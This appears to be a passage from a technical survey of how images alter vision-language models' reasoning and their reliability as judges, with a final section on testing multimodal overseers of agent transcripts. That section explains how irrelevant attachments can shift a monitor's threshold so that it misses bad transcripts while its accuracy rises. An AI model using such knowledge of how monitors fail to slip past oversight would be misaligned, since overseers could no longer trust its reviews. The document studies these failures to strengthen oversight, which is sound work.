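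### Short answers to problems the model could read

On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 617 characters with typed text and 32 with images, which is too few to work through a problem with several steps. Pixtral's answers shrank from 115 characters to 22.

Misreading can't explain Qwen3-VL-8B's low score. The model scored 94.8% from its own transcripts, about 1 point higher than from the original text (T − R ≈ −1) and 64 points higher than from the images (R − V = 64). When asked to transcribe and solve the problem in one response, it recovered less than half of the loss, even though it had the transcript in context.

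The two-step method isn't always a reliable test of reading, though. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% directly from the images but only 68.2% from its transcripts of them. It could read the images, so something else in the procedure must have gone wrong. An operator who plans to transcribe images before grading them should check that this helps the model they are using.

Two further checks support the idea that misreading is a small part of the problem. Across models and tasks, the error rate in transcripts had almost no relationship with accuracy (a correlation of 0.16). The font changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. But when Sun and colleagues had two models transcribe samples in that font, the models got at most about 6% of words wrong, and the questions they misread weren't clearly the ones they failed. A few misreadings could still matter, since one wrong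 digit can make a sum wrong.

The team also classified 5,245 errors. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed its changes and settled the final list. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with typed text and 16.7% with images. Format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares for factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues infer that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact, but if a model makes more errors overall, a constant share means more factual and reasoning errors. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B got 22% of questions wrong from text and 29% from images. If factual errors kept the same share there, the model made about a third more of them. The answer lengths and the transcript scores are better evidence than the classification.

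### Training a model on its own solutions

To restore the missing reasoning, the team used self-distillation, which means training a model on its own output:

1. Give the model typed problems and record its solutions.
2. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. Pair each solution with a picture of its problem.
4. Train the model to write that solution when it gets the picture.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way on GSM8K's training problems, using LoRA, and varied which parts of the model could change.

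| Part trained | Accuracy with images | Accuracy with typed text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 93.6 |
| Language model only | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| Image encoder only | 85.3 | 93.3 |
| Both | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Both, with wrong solutions left in | 91.3 | 93.7 |

The model was trained only on solutions it had written itself, and its accuracy with images rose by 62 points. Those solutions could hardly have taught it arithmetic it couldn't already do. Extra practice at arithmetic doesn't explain the gain either, since accuracy with typed text barely changed.

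The run that trained only the image encoder is even more telling. The language model's weights stayed exactly as they were, yet the system went from 31% to 85%. The language model could therefore already solve most of these problems from image tokens, and the training changed those tokens in a way that got it to do so. (The score with typed text still moved by 0.3 points in this run. That must be random variation, because the encoder plays no part when there is no image.)

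Leaving wrong solutions in the training data made the result only about a point worse, which also suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its working. The improvement carried over from one test to another. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU questions cut its gap on GSM8K from 62.9 points to 8.6, and the same training cut InternVL3-8B's gap from 35.5 to 2.2.

However, a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Training on MMLU also shrank Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU itself from 7.4 points to 0.5, but nearly all of that change came from its score with typed text falling from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its score with images rose by less than a point.

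The tendency to answer briefly may come from multimodal tuning, since many image questions in the training data have answers of only a few words. This tendency resembles the preference for number words that Zhu and colleagues found after training a model to count. Sun and colleagues recommend training models on longer solutions to image problems. For people using an existing model, they suggest prompting it for step-by-step reasoning.

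### Adding the picture to text that is already complete

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, tested models on text and image together, which Sun and colleagues did not. Their benchmark, CrossMath, consists of puzzles in which arithmetic equations cross in a grid, like words in a crossword. The model has to fill in the missing numbers, some of which depend on others. Each of the 250 test puzzles comes as an image, as a typed table, and as both, and people checked that the versions match.

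These are the scores for Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Input | Missing numbers right | Whole puzzles right |
|---|---|---|
| Typed table | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Typed table and image | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Image | 35.7% | 12.4% |

Adding the image lowered the score on whole puzzles by 18 percentage points, or about 45 of the 250 puzzles, far too many to be chance. The drop is also much larger than a white image or random pixels usually cause in the text reasoning tests.

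It is less clear how often this happens. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that adding the image "frequently" lowers the score, but in their results they call the drop consistent. Qwen3.6-Plus got 79.6% of whole puzzles right, the best combined score. They describe its score with typed tables as comparable to the other top models' scores, so adding the image would have lowered its score by around 13 points. All the models they name belong to the Qwen family, so the result may not hold for other developers' models.

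Qwen3.5-Plus may do worse with both the table and the image because it sometimes works from the image instead of the table. If it solved about 80% of the puzzles as well as it does from the table alone and the other 20% as badly as it does from the image alone, it would score close to its actual results on both measures. The fit is rough, and the model could also mix the two sources within one puzzle. The study did not test a blank image or a picture of a different puzzle, so it can't show whether the picture's content lowered the scores or whether any attachment would have.

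Xu and colleagues argue that the low scores with images alone come from reasoning, not perception. Their best evidence is that the models made few mistakes when copying the puzzles into tables. Accuracy also falls as the chain of dependent numbers gets longer, which they think perception errors can't explain. But reading errors add up along a chain too. With images, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% as the chains grew longer. A model that gets each step right 42% of the time, for any reason, would get four in a row right only 3% of the time. Removing the borders between cells also hurt performance, so finding the right cell may be part of the difficulty.

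Training also helped here, but the result is harder to interpret than the self-distillation result. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on images of puzzles, with solutions written by a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning. Whole-puzzle accuracy rose from 3.2% to 50.4% with images and from 44.0% to 76.4% with typed tables. The large gain with tables suggests that the model learned a better way to solve the puzzles, so the result doesn't show that it already had the skill before training.

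### Wrong text beside a clear image

Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust text when they should trust the picture. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models questions about images along with a short text that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. To measure which source a model followed, the team took the questions where the image alone and the text alone led it to different answers. They then calculated the text preference ratio:

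text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

| Model | VQAv2 accuracy, image → with wrong text | Text preference | MathVista accuracy, image → with wrong text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 10% | 56.3 → 49.3 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 27% | 58.9 → 41.2 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 → 25.5 | 83% | 41.0 → 19.8 | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 29% | 55.4 → 28.9 | 70% |
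| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 86% | 35.8 → 19.7 | 84% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 68% | 34.0 → 21.7 | 68% |

VQAv2 contains questions about everyday photographs, and MathVista contains mathematics questions about pictures. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so a model with a fairly low ratio can still lose a lot of accuracy, as Qwen2-VL-7B did on VQAv2.

The team also tested whether models could identify the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, where a phishing site can hide a misleading brand name. Misleading names cut the accuracy of Molmo-7B, an open model, from 87% to 41%, but did not affect GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. A judge that similarly relies on text over the image could approve a false description of an image it was given.

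### What decides which source a model follows

Deng and colleagues measured how confident a model was in its answer when it had only the text or only the image. When given both, the model tended to follow the source that had made it more confident. If neither source had made it confident, it often gave an answer that matched neither.

Text had more influence when it was more relevant to the question. It also had more influence when it came before the image, at least in Phi-3.5, the model used to test order. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed wrong text less often, but the 34-billion-parameter version still did so in about two thirds of conflicts. Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

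The task matters too. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one of them harder to read. They blurred the images and added noise to them, and deleted or replaced characters in the text. In the arithmetic tests, the image and the text contained different word problems. In the chart tests, a chart and a written report gave conflicting answers to the same question.

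They tracked each model's preference with a margin:

m = (average log-probability per token of the text's answer) − (the same for the image's answer)

The next table shows how far the median margin moved toward the clean source when the other source was badly degraded. A shift of 1 means the ratio of the two average probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7.

| Model | Arithmetic, image degraded | Arithmetic, text degraded | Charts, chart degraded | Charts, report degraded |
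|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

(The arithmetic problems are from GSM8K.)

In arithmetic, blurring the image hardly affected four of the six models, possibly because they were already following the text. With charts, blurring the image affected all six models more than garbling the report did. Two much newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same chart pattern in their written answers, and GPT-5.6-Luna also showed the arithmetic pattern.

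The reversal remained when the team replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, so it doesn't depend on bars and axes. It also remained after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when the model had only that source. One untested explanation is that the arithmetic models had to choose which of two problems to solve, and models usually find their task in the typed text, whereas in the chart test the question was the same whichever source they used. The margin favored the same source as the model's written answer in only about 75% of clear cases, so it is an imperfect guide to behavior.

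These conflict results are compatible with CrossMath, because even the models that relied most on text sometimes followed the image. The redundant picture would not have affected a model that always relied on text, but occasionally following the picture would be enough to lower the score on a puzzle that the model reads much better as a table.

Training also affects the balance. In *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with fully labeled diagrams. In one run, the text repeated everything in the diagram. In another, they removed the repeated information from the text, so the model had to use the diagram.

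| Training | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy when the diagram is needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 30.0% | 7.8 |
| Full text | 74.2% | 53.8% | 20.5 |
| Partial text | 63.4% | 60.4% | 3.0 |

Both training runs raised both scores, but training with complete text more than doubled the gap. The model could earn its reward without processing the diagram in detail, so the reward did less to encourage learning to use it.

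Deng and colleagues reduced models' preference for text with just 1,000 training examples, which mixed plain text questions with image questions accompanied by correct, wrong, irrelevant or no extra text. The training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 28.7% to 71.3% when the accompanying text was wrong. Models trained without the plain text questions tended to reject the accompanying text even when it was right.

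## Multimodal models as judges of text

There is less direct evidence on judging than on answering questions. In one family of models, text-only versions became better judges of text than a vision-language version trained on the same preferences. But another vision-language model derived from the same text model did much better, so a large loss doesn't seem inevitable. When a judge needs the image, the usual problem is that it relies too little on the image. No published tests seem to have had a current model grade the same written answers with and without a blank image.

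### Rating mistakes in captions

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared how people and models judge flawed image descriptions. Two native speakers of Chinese wrote a correct description of each photograph, then changed a single character to introduce a mistake about a person's age or gender, or about the color or type of their clothing. The main test used 32 flawed descriptions, four for each of eight photographs.

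Twenty-five university students rated every description from 0 to 100 in two conditions. They saw the flawed description with the photograph in the image condition and with the correct description in the text condition. Two multimodal models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao, also rated the descriptions in both conditions. Two text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated them only in the text condition.

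The table shows how closely each model's scores followed the students' ratings. Unlike rank correlation, Pearson correlation also depends on how well the scores fit a straight line.

| Model and input | Ratings from text: Pearson | Ratings from text: rank | Ratings from images: Pearson | Ratings from images: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, text | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
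| Doubao, text | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, text | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Doubao, image | – | – | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, image | – | – | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the text-only models agreed with people better than the multimodal ones did. The difference is clearest in the last column, where both DeepSeek models are well ahead of GPT-4o and Doubao with images, but the models in that comparison had different inputs. When all four models and the students got text, the DeepSeek models led on Pearson correlation by only 0.02 to 0.05. On rank correlation, Doubao came first and DeepSeek-R1 last. With 32 descriptions, a correlation of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so these gaps are small.

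The models also differ in training data and probably in size. They come from three developers, and none is the base model of another. The descriptions were in Chinese, which may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The gap in rank correlation with the text ratings is larger between the two DeepSeek models than between DeepSeek-V3 and either multimodal model, so differences unrelated to images are large enough to explain the result.

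### Did withholding the image help?

The second finding comes from comparing each multimodal model with itself, which removes that problem. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the ratings people gave while looking at the photographs rose from 0.51 to 0.67 when it received text instead of the photograph. Doubao's rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Pearson correlations hardly changed.

However, Sun and colleagues replaced the photograph with a correct description, so the model only had to compare two sentences that differed by one character. The result suggests that a good description can replace a photograph, not that a photograph disturbs the judgment of text. To test the second claim, they would have needed a third condition with both the correct description and the photograph.

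The switch to text also made the models much more lenient. These are average scores, calculated from the published estimates.

| Mistake | People, image → text | GPT-4o, image → text | Doubao, image → text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 53 → 51 | 46 → 78 | 39 → 66 |
| Type of clothing | 53 → 59 | 59 → 87 | 35 → 70 |
| Color | 33 → 38 | 48 → 79 | 29 → 62 |
| Gender | 25 → 26 | 37 → 70 | 25 → 44 |

From the image condition to the text condition, people's average scores changed by at most 6 points, while GPT-4o's rose by about 30. GPT-4o ranked the descriptions better with text, but its scores were much closer to people's with the image. With a pass mark of 60, people would on average have failed descriptions with any of the four kinds of mistake in both conditions. GPT-4o would have failed all four kinds with the image but passed them all with text.

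The prompts may explain some of this. The text prompt included an instruction to consider how close the two descriptions were in meaning, and a sentence with one wrong character is close in most respects. The image prompt was only about overall quality. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, since GPT-4o and Doubao are closed systems, they might also use different internal models for text and images.

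### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models allow a better-controlled comparison. A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a single number, which developers use to train other models. To build one, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces its last layer with a small network that outputs a score r. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where people or another model preferred one answer, y₁, to the other, y₂. Training then minimizes

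loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Researchers test the finished model by counting how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing gets 50%. Like rank correlation, this measure stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Switching to text had roughly that effect on GPT-4o's scores.

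*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two text-only models, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Qwen3, on the same text preferences. Both text-only models did better than the VLM on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of text-only preference pairs. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of judging because both models had the same reward training, although their other training may have differed in more than the addition of images.

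Zhang and colleagues conclude that text-only language models are "inherently more adept" at judging text. Their other results make "inherently" hard to accept.

| Reward model | Preference pairs used in training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200,000 multimodal | 76.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63,000 text-only | 84.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven sets, text and multimodal | 80.9 | 68.7 |
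| InternVL3-8B | The same seven sets | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Average of the two VLMs above | The same seven sets | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| The same, with a text-only Qwen3 model added | Text pairs only for Qwen3 | 88.3 | 77.1 |

InternVL3-8B is also a VLM built from Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter language model, yet it scored 5.1 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL on RewardBench and 7.5 points higher on RM-Bench. How a developer adds images therefore seems to matter a lot. On preference tests with images, InternVL3 averaged 78.1 against Qwen2.5-VL's 81.0, so Qwen2.5-VL may have lost some skill with text as it gained skill with images.

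The preference data matter too. Qwen2.5-VL judged text better after training on 63,000 well-chosen text pairs than after training on the much larger mixture. In a separate comparison of base models, it scored only 50.2% on RM-Bench, no better than guessing. It scored 65.8% after training on the multimodal set in the table, so the setups must have differed. A low score like 50.2% reflects the reward training more than the VLM's ability.

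Text preferences transferred to images fairly well. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 71.5 on the multimodal tests when trained only on the 63,000 text pairs, compared with 74.0 when trained on the best multimodal set. *MSRL* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on text judgments improves a model's judgments of multimodal answers. Multimodal preferences transferred poorly to text, since adding multimodal pairs to the text pairs gave Qwen2.5-VL no advantage on text. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate text-only reward model and choosing between it and the multimodal one according to the input.

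### A multimodal reward model that kept up

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case with no overall loss in judging text. It lists a reward model built on a vision-language model, whose language model is InternLM2-7B, beside InternLM2-7B-Reward, a text-only reward model also derived from InternLM2-7B.

| Test | Text-only | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 87.6 | 88.6 |
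| – Chat | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| – Chat, hard | 69.5 | 83.8 |
| – Safety | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| – Reasoning | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| – Chat | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| – Math | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| – Code | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| – Safety | 85.5 | 93.8 |

The multimodal model's overall lead is doubtful, and it is fairest to call the two models tied. The multimodal model's four RewardBench scores average 88.1, not the published 88.6, and its four RM-Bench scores average 66.7, which would put it slightly behind the text-only model. The text-only model's averages match its published totals.

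Despite the overall tie, the multimodal model was 14 points better on hard chat questions and 15.5 points worse at judging mathematics, so the overall score is little help to a user who needs a judge for mathematical proofs. The loss in mathematics fits the drop in arithmetic that early VLMs showed after multimodal tuning, but here the preference data also differed. Zang and colleagues' text pairs covered instruction following, general chat and safety, and the mathematics problems they added came with images.

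### Judging relevance

Search systems judge text in another way when they decide how relevant a document is to a query. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the system ranks documents by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained embedding models from Qwen3-VL and list their scores beside those of Qwen's text-only embedding models on a large multilingual text benchmark. These are some of the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

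| Task | Text-only | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding relevant documents) | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| Reranking (reordering a short list) | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Classification | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Matching translations | 80.9 | 77.5 |
| Deciding whether two texts match | 86.4 | 81.1 |
| Similarity of sentences | 81.1 | 75.4 |
| Average over all tasks | 70.6 | 67.9 |

The vision-language model scored lower on eight of the nine kinds of task, though it nearly matched the text-only model at retrieval and reranking. It lost the most on tasks that compare two texts closely. Of these, the similarity task most resembles rating, because it compares the model's scores with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. The benchmark measures this agreement by rank correlation, so the 5.7-point drop reflects a worse ordering of the sentence pairs rather than a general shift in the scores.

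These models belong to the same family but were trained differently. The developers of the vision-language version trained it on images, video and text, and used LoRA. Because of these differences, the gap can't be attributed to images alone.

The smaller vision-language and text-only models don't match in size. The 2-billion-parameter vision-language model averaged slightly lower than the 0.6-billion-parameter text-only model (63.9 to 64.3) but scored higher on retrieval (67.1 to 64.6). So even within one family, which kind of model does better depends on the task.

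Li and colleagues also trained rerankers, which work much more like a judge. A reranker reads the query and document together and answers yes or no to whether the document is relevant. Its score comes from the relative strength of the two answers. The published comparison doesn't include Qwen's text-only rerankers, so it can't show whether this kind of judgment got worse.

### Judges that overlook the image

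The opposite failure occurs when a judge needs the image but relies on the text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of this in a study where models judged answers to questions about images. On a small sample, the study withheld the image from OpenAI's GPT-4V or replaced it with a detailed description. When GPT-4V had to pick the better of two answers and people had a clear preference, it agreed with them 86.8% of the time with no visual information and 87.8% with the description. Scoring single answers was harder without the image. The correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores was 0.30 with no visual information and 0.44 with the description.

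Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that text-only models could judge such answers if given good descriptions. But descriptions lowered the score correlations of all three older text-only models they tried, including GPT-3.5, from 0.22 to 0.15.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in more detail in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using Chen and colleagues' benchmark and VL-RewardBench. Removing the image changed the accuracy of six judges by between −2.9 and +1.0 points on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, and lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench.

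These judges seem to favor whichever answer offers more explanation, facts or detail. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the picture doesn't show. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible, while the other invents a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, even though the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly.

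To measure this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering which was correct. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

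As a judge, GPT-4o got 85.3% of the first group right and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a bias of 41 points.

People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. Always picking the more informative answer would therefore match people's choices about 68% of the time, and none of the eight judges tested in the ordinary way did that well. If people's preferences were split evenly between the more and less informative answers, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to about 56%, close to guessing. The benchmark's usual score is weak evidence of whether a judge uses the picture.

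Longer answers tend to be more informative, so this bias could be the familiar preference for length. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the bias shrank but remained between 26 and 46 points. Withholding the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, so the judges were making some use of the image.

The measure has two weaknesses. GPT-4o supplied the informativeness labels, so a judge that rates informativeness similarly will look more biased. People may also have preferred some shorter answers for their clarity, not because the longer ones contradicted the picture. Neither weakness seems enough to explain a 59-point gap.

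### Correcting the answers first

The remedy, called BIRCH, turns the relevant parts of the image into text before the judge decides:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and corrects or removes anything the image doesn't support.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference.
3. It compares the original answers with that reference.

In a simpler version, the judge answers the question and uses its answer as the reference. This made GPT-4o too likely to reject correct details that its own answer left out. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

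| Method | All pairs | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

Across eight models and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points and roughly doubled the time per judgment. It helped strong models most, presumably because they made better corrections. But GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the cases where people preferred the less informative one.

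The reference, like the correct descriptions in the caption study, lets the judge compare text with text. This may be easier for models than checking a long answer against a picture, just as some models solve a problem better from their own transcript of it than from an image.

Even a blank image can shift how readily a model refuses, so a judge that ignores what a picture shows may still be affected by its presence. Zou and colleagues compare overall accuracy with and without the image. Unlike an influence rate, this comparison can miss changed verdicts when new errors and corrections cancel out.

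### What a score of 70 to 76% means

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* is a newer test of multimodal judges. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) list its scores for three of the strongest judges at the time: 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.2% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. They say multimodal judges lag behind text judges, and attribute the low scores to a failure in how vision-language models process visual evidence.

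The scores don't show that learning to use images damaged these models' judgment of text. The benchmark has four parts, each with 1,000 pairs, in which judges compare pictures generated from a prompt, edited pictures, replies that mix text and pictures, and answers to visual reasoning problems. A text-only model can't do most of these tasks, so the multimodal judges have no earlier score to compare theirs with.

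Comparing the scores with those from text benchmarks also doesn't show whether adding images weakened a model's judgment, because text benchmarks vary so much in difficulty. One text-only reward model in Zang and colleagues' tables, built on Llama 3.1, scored 92.5% on RewardBench and 70.1% on RM-Bench.

Training for the task can also change the score a lot. Kumar and colleagues trained a Qwen3-VL model to describe the images, list the claims in each answer and check those claims against its descriptions before scoring. They also rewarded it for keeping the same preference when the two answers swapped places. Its score rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, so much of the original shortfall evidently came from a lack of training in this kind of judging.

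Before that training, they tested the same model on 500 pairs each from the editing and reasoning parts, with the real images, a blank gray square, or images from other pairs. Accuracy fell close to chance with both the blank and the wrong images. This effect is far bigger than the one Zou and colleagues found, probably because many of these pairs can't be judged from the text alone. The model's preferences were least consistent when it was given the wrong images, which also did more harm than blank ones in the word ratings.

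### Screenshots, text records or both

Computer-using agents operate websites and apps, and a judge decides from the record of a run whether the agent completed its task. The judge often has a choice of evidence, which may include screenshots, a list of the agent's actions, and an accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons, links and other elements on a page).

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares judges that assess web agents' runs from screenshots, accessibility trees or both. Judges given only screenshots had higher precision (a larger share of the runs they called successful were successful), while those given only trees had higher recall (they recognized more of the successful runs). Judges given both did worse than those given only screenshots, and the paper suggests that the extra information distracted them.

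Here the unhelpful addition was text, not an image. Accessibility trees can be very long, so length alone might explain the drop. The result is a reason to doubt that more evidence always helps a judge, but it isn't evidence that images weaken judgments of text. The difference between screenshots and trees could also partly reflect a change in the judge's threshold rather than its sensitivity, because a stricter judge usually has higher precision and lower recall.

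None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. A judge like this would approve a lot of bad work if used for oversight, and an agent trained on the runs it accepted would learn from many failed ones.

More recent judges have done better on phone apps, though the tasks are different. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on 931 runs. A simple judge using GPT-5-mini was right 90.8% of the time, with a precision of 88.3%. WebJudge, which first rates every screenshot for relevance, was right 87.6% of the time with the same model and used 20 times as many tokens. The difference in accuracy is statistically clear. The comparison is between procedures, not between text and images, but it suggests that examining each screenshot separately isn't worth the extra tokens.

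*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well judges of agent runs agree with people. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so if people mark 80% of runs as failures, a judge that rejects every run agrees with them 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The paper also lists which judges use screenshots and which use the action history. Since the judges differ in other ways too, comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of either input.

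Screenshots and text records sometimes both lack the evidence a judge needs. For example, either may show that an agent pressed "save" without showing whether the file was written to disk. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that judges therefore need to gather evidence themselves by interacting with the computer after the run. If a judge with screenshots makes a mistake on such a task, the cause may be missing information, and a judge reading only the text record would probably make the same mistake.

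## How to test a multimodal overseer

An operator can test whether attachments affect an overseer by running it several times on the same transcripts and changing only what comes with the text. A transcript is the written record of another system's work, including its messages, its actions and any reasoning it wrote down, and the overseer has to flag the bad ones. The operator should report missed bad transcripts and false alarms separately, because an attachment can raise accuracy while making the overseer miss more bad transcripts. Several published evaluations of such judges include some of the runs below, but none seems to include all of them.

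### Seven runs on the same transcripts

| Run | What the judge receives | Compare with | Question the difference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Text, given to the text-only base model | Text | Did multimodal training cost skill at judging text? |
| Text | Text alone | – | – |
| Repeat | The same text a second time | Text | How many verdicts change when nothing has changed? |
| Filler | Text plus neutral filler with as many tokens as the image | Text | Does a longer prompt matter? |
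| Blank | Text plus a blank image | Filler | Does an image matter beyond its length? |
| Unrelated | Text plus a screenshot from another transcript | Blank | Does irrelevant content distract the judge? |
| Real | Text plus the transcript's own screenshot | Text | Does the screenshot help overall? |

Comparing the real screenshot with the blank one also shows how much the judge gains from what the screenshot contains.

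The audio version of the test uses silence and a recording from another transcript instead of images. Unneeded sound can also hurt performance on tasks other than text questions. In *OmniGUI* (2026), a test of agents that operate smartphones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni did worse on tasks that needed only a still image when they were also given audio and video.

Every run except the base one should use the same model version and reasoning mode. If the judge normally gets five screenshots, the blank run should use five blank images of the same size. The filler should go where the images would go. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 have no publicly available text-only ancestor, so the operator can substitute the best text-only judge available. That comparison helps with choosing a judge but doesn't show the effect of multimodal training.

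The operator also needs to know which transcripts require their screenshots. One way to find out is to have people label each transcript from the text alone, then again with the screenshots. As in the reasoning tests, replacing the screenshot with a blank or unrelated image should not change the overseer's accuracy where the text was enough, but should lower it where the screenshot was needed.

People should label the transcripts before they see the judge's output. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the judge's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some of those changes probably corrected oversights, but labels revised this way are no longer an independent check on the judge.

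A judge that flagged nothing would pass every test of whether attachments change its verdicts. The test therefore needs some transcripts in which an edited fact should change the verdict, such as a payment that failed instead of going through. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses this approach in simulated grid worlds, checking that judges keep their verdicts when only the presentation changes and revise them when the events change.

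### How accuracy can hide missed cases

Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are bad. It has a sensitivity (d') of 2 and a threshold (c) of 0. The table shows what happens if an attached image moves the threshold by half a unit in either direction and leaves the sensitivity alone. (The case is invented, but a blank image shifted refusal thresholds by 0.42 on average in the study by Zhang and colleagues.)

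| | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Bad transcripts missed | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 302 | 156 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 84% | 93% |

Raising the threshold to +0.5 increases accuracy from 84% to 93% but nearly doubles the number of missed cases. Good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so accuracy mostly measures false alarms, and an overseer that never flagged anything would score 98%.

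The higher threshold avoids 90 false alarms but adds 3 misses, so it makes sense if one miss does less harm than 30 false alarms. The operator should choose the threshold, but here an irrelevant image raised it.

*AgentRewardBench* seems to show a similar effect. A GPT-4o mini judge had to flag runs in which a web agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and the published rates imply that there were 72 such runs. Given a text outline of the final page, the judge caught 51 of them and flagged about 700 runs in all. When it also got a screenshot, it caught 23 and flagged about 350. If these were the benchmark's 1,106 test runs, accuracy rose from about 39% to 66% even though the judge caught fewer than half as many bad runs. The judge did poorly in both conditions. It flagged 71% of the bad runs and about 64% of the others without the screenshot, and 32% of each with it.

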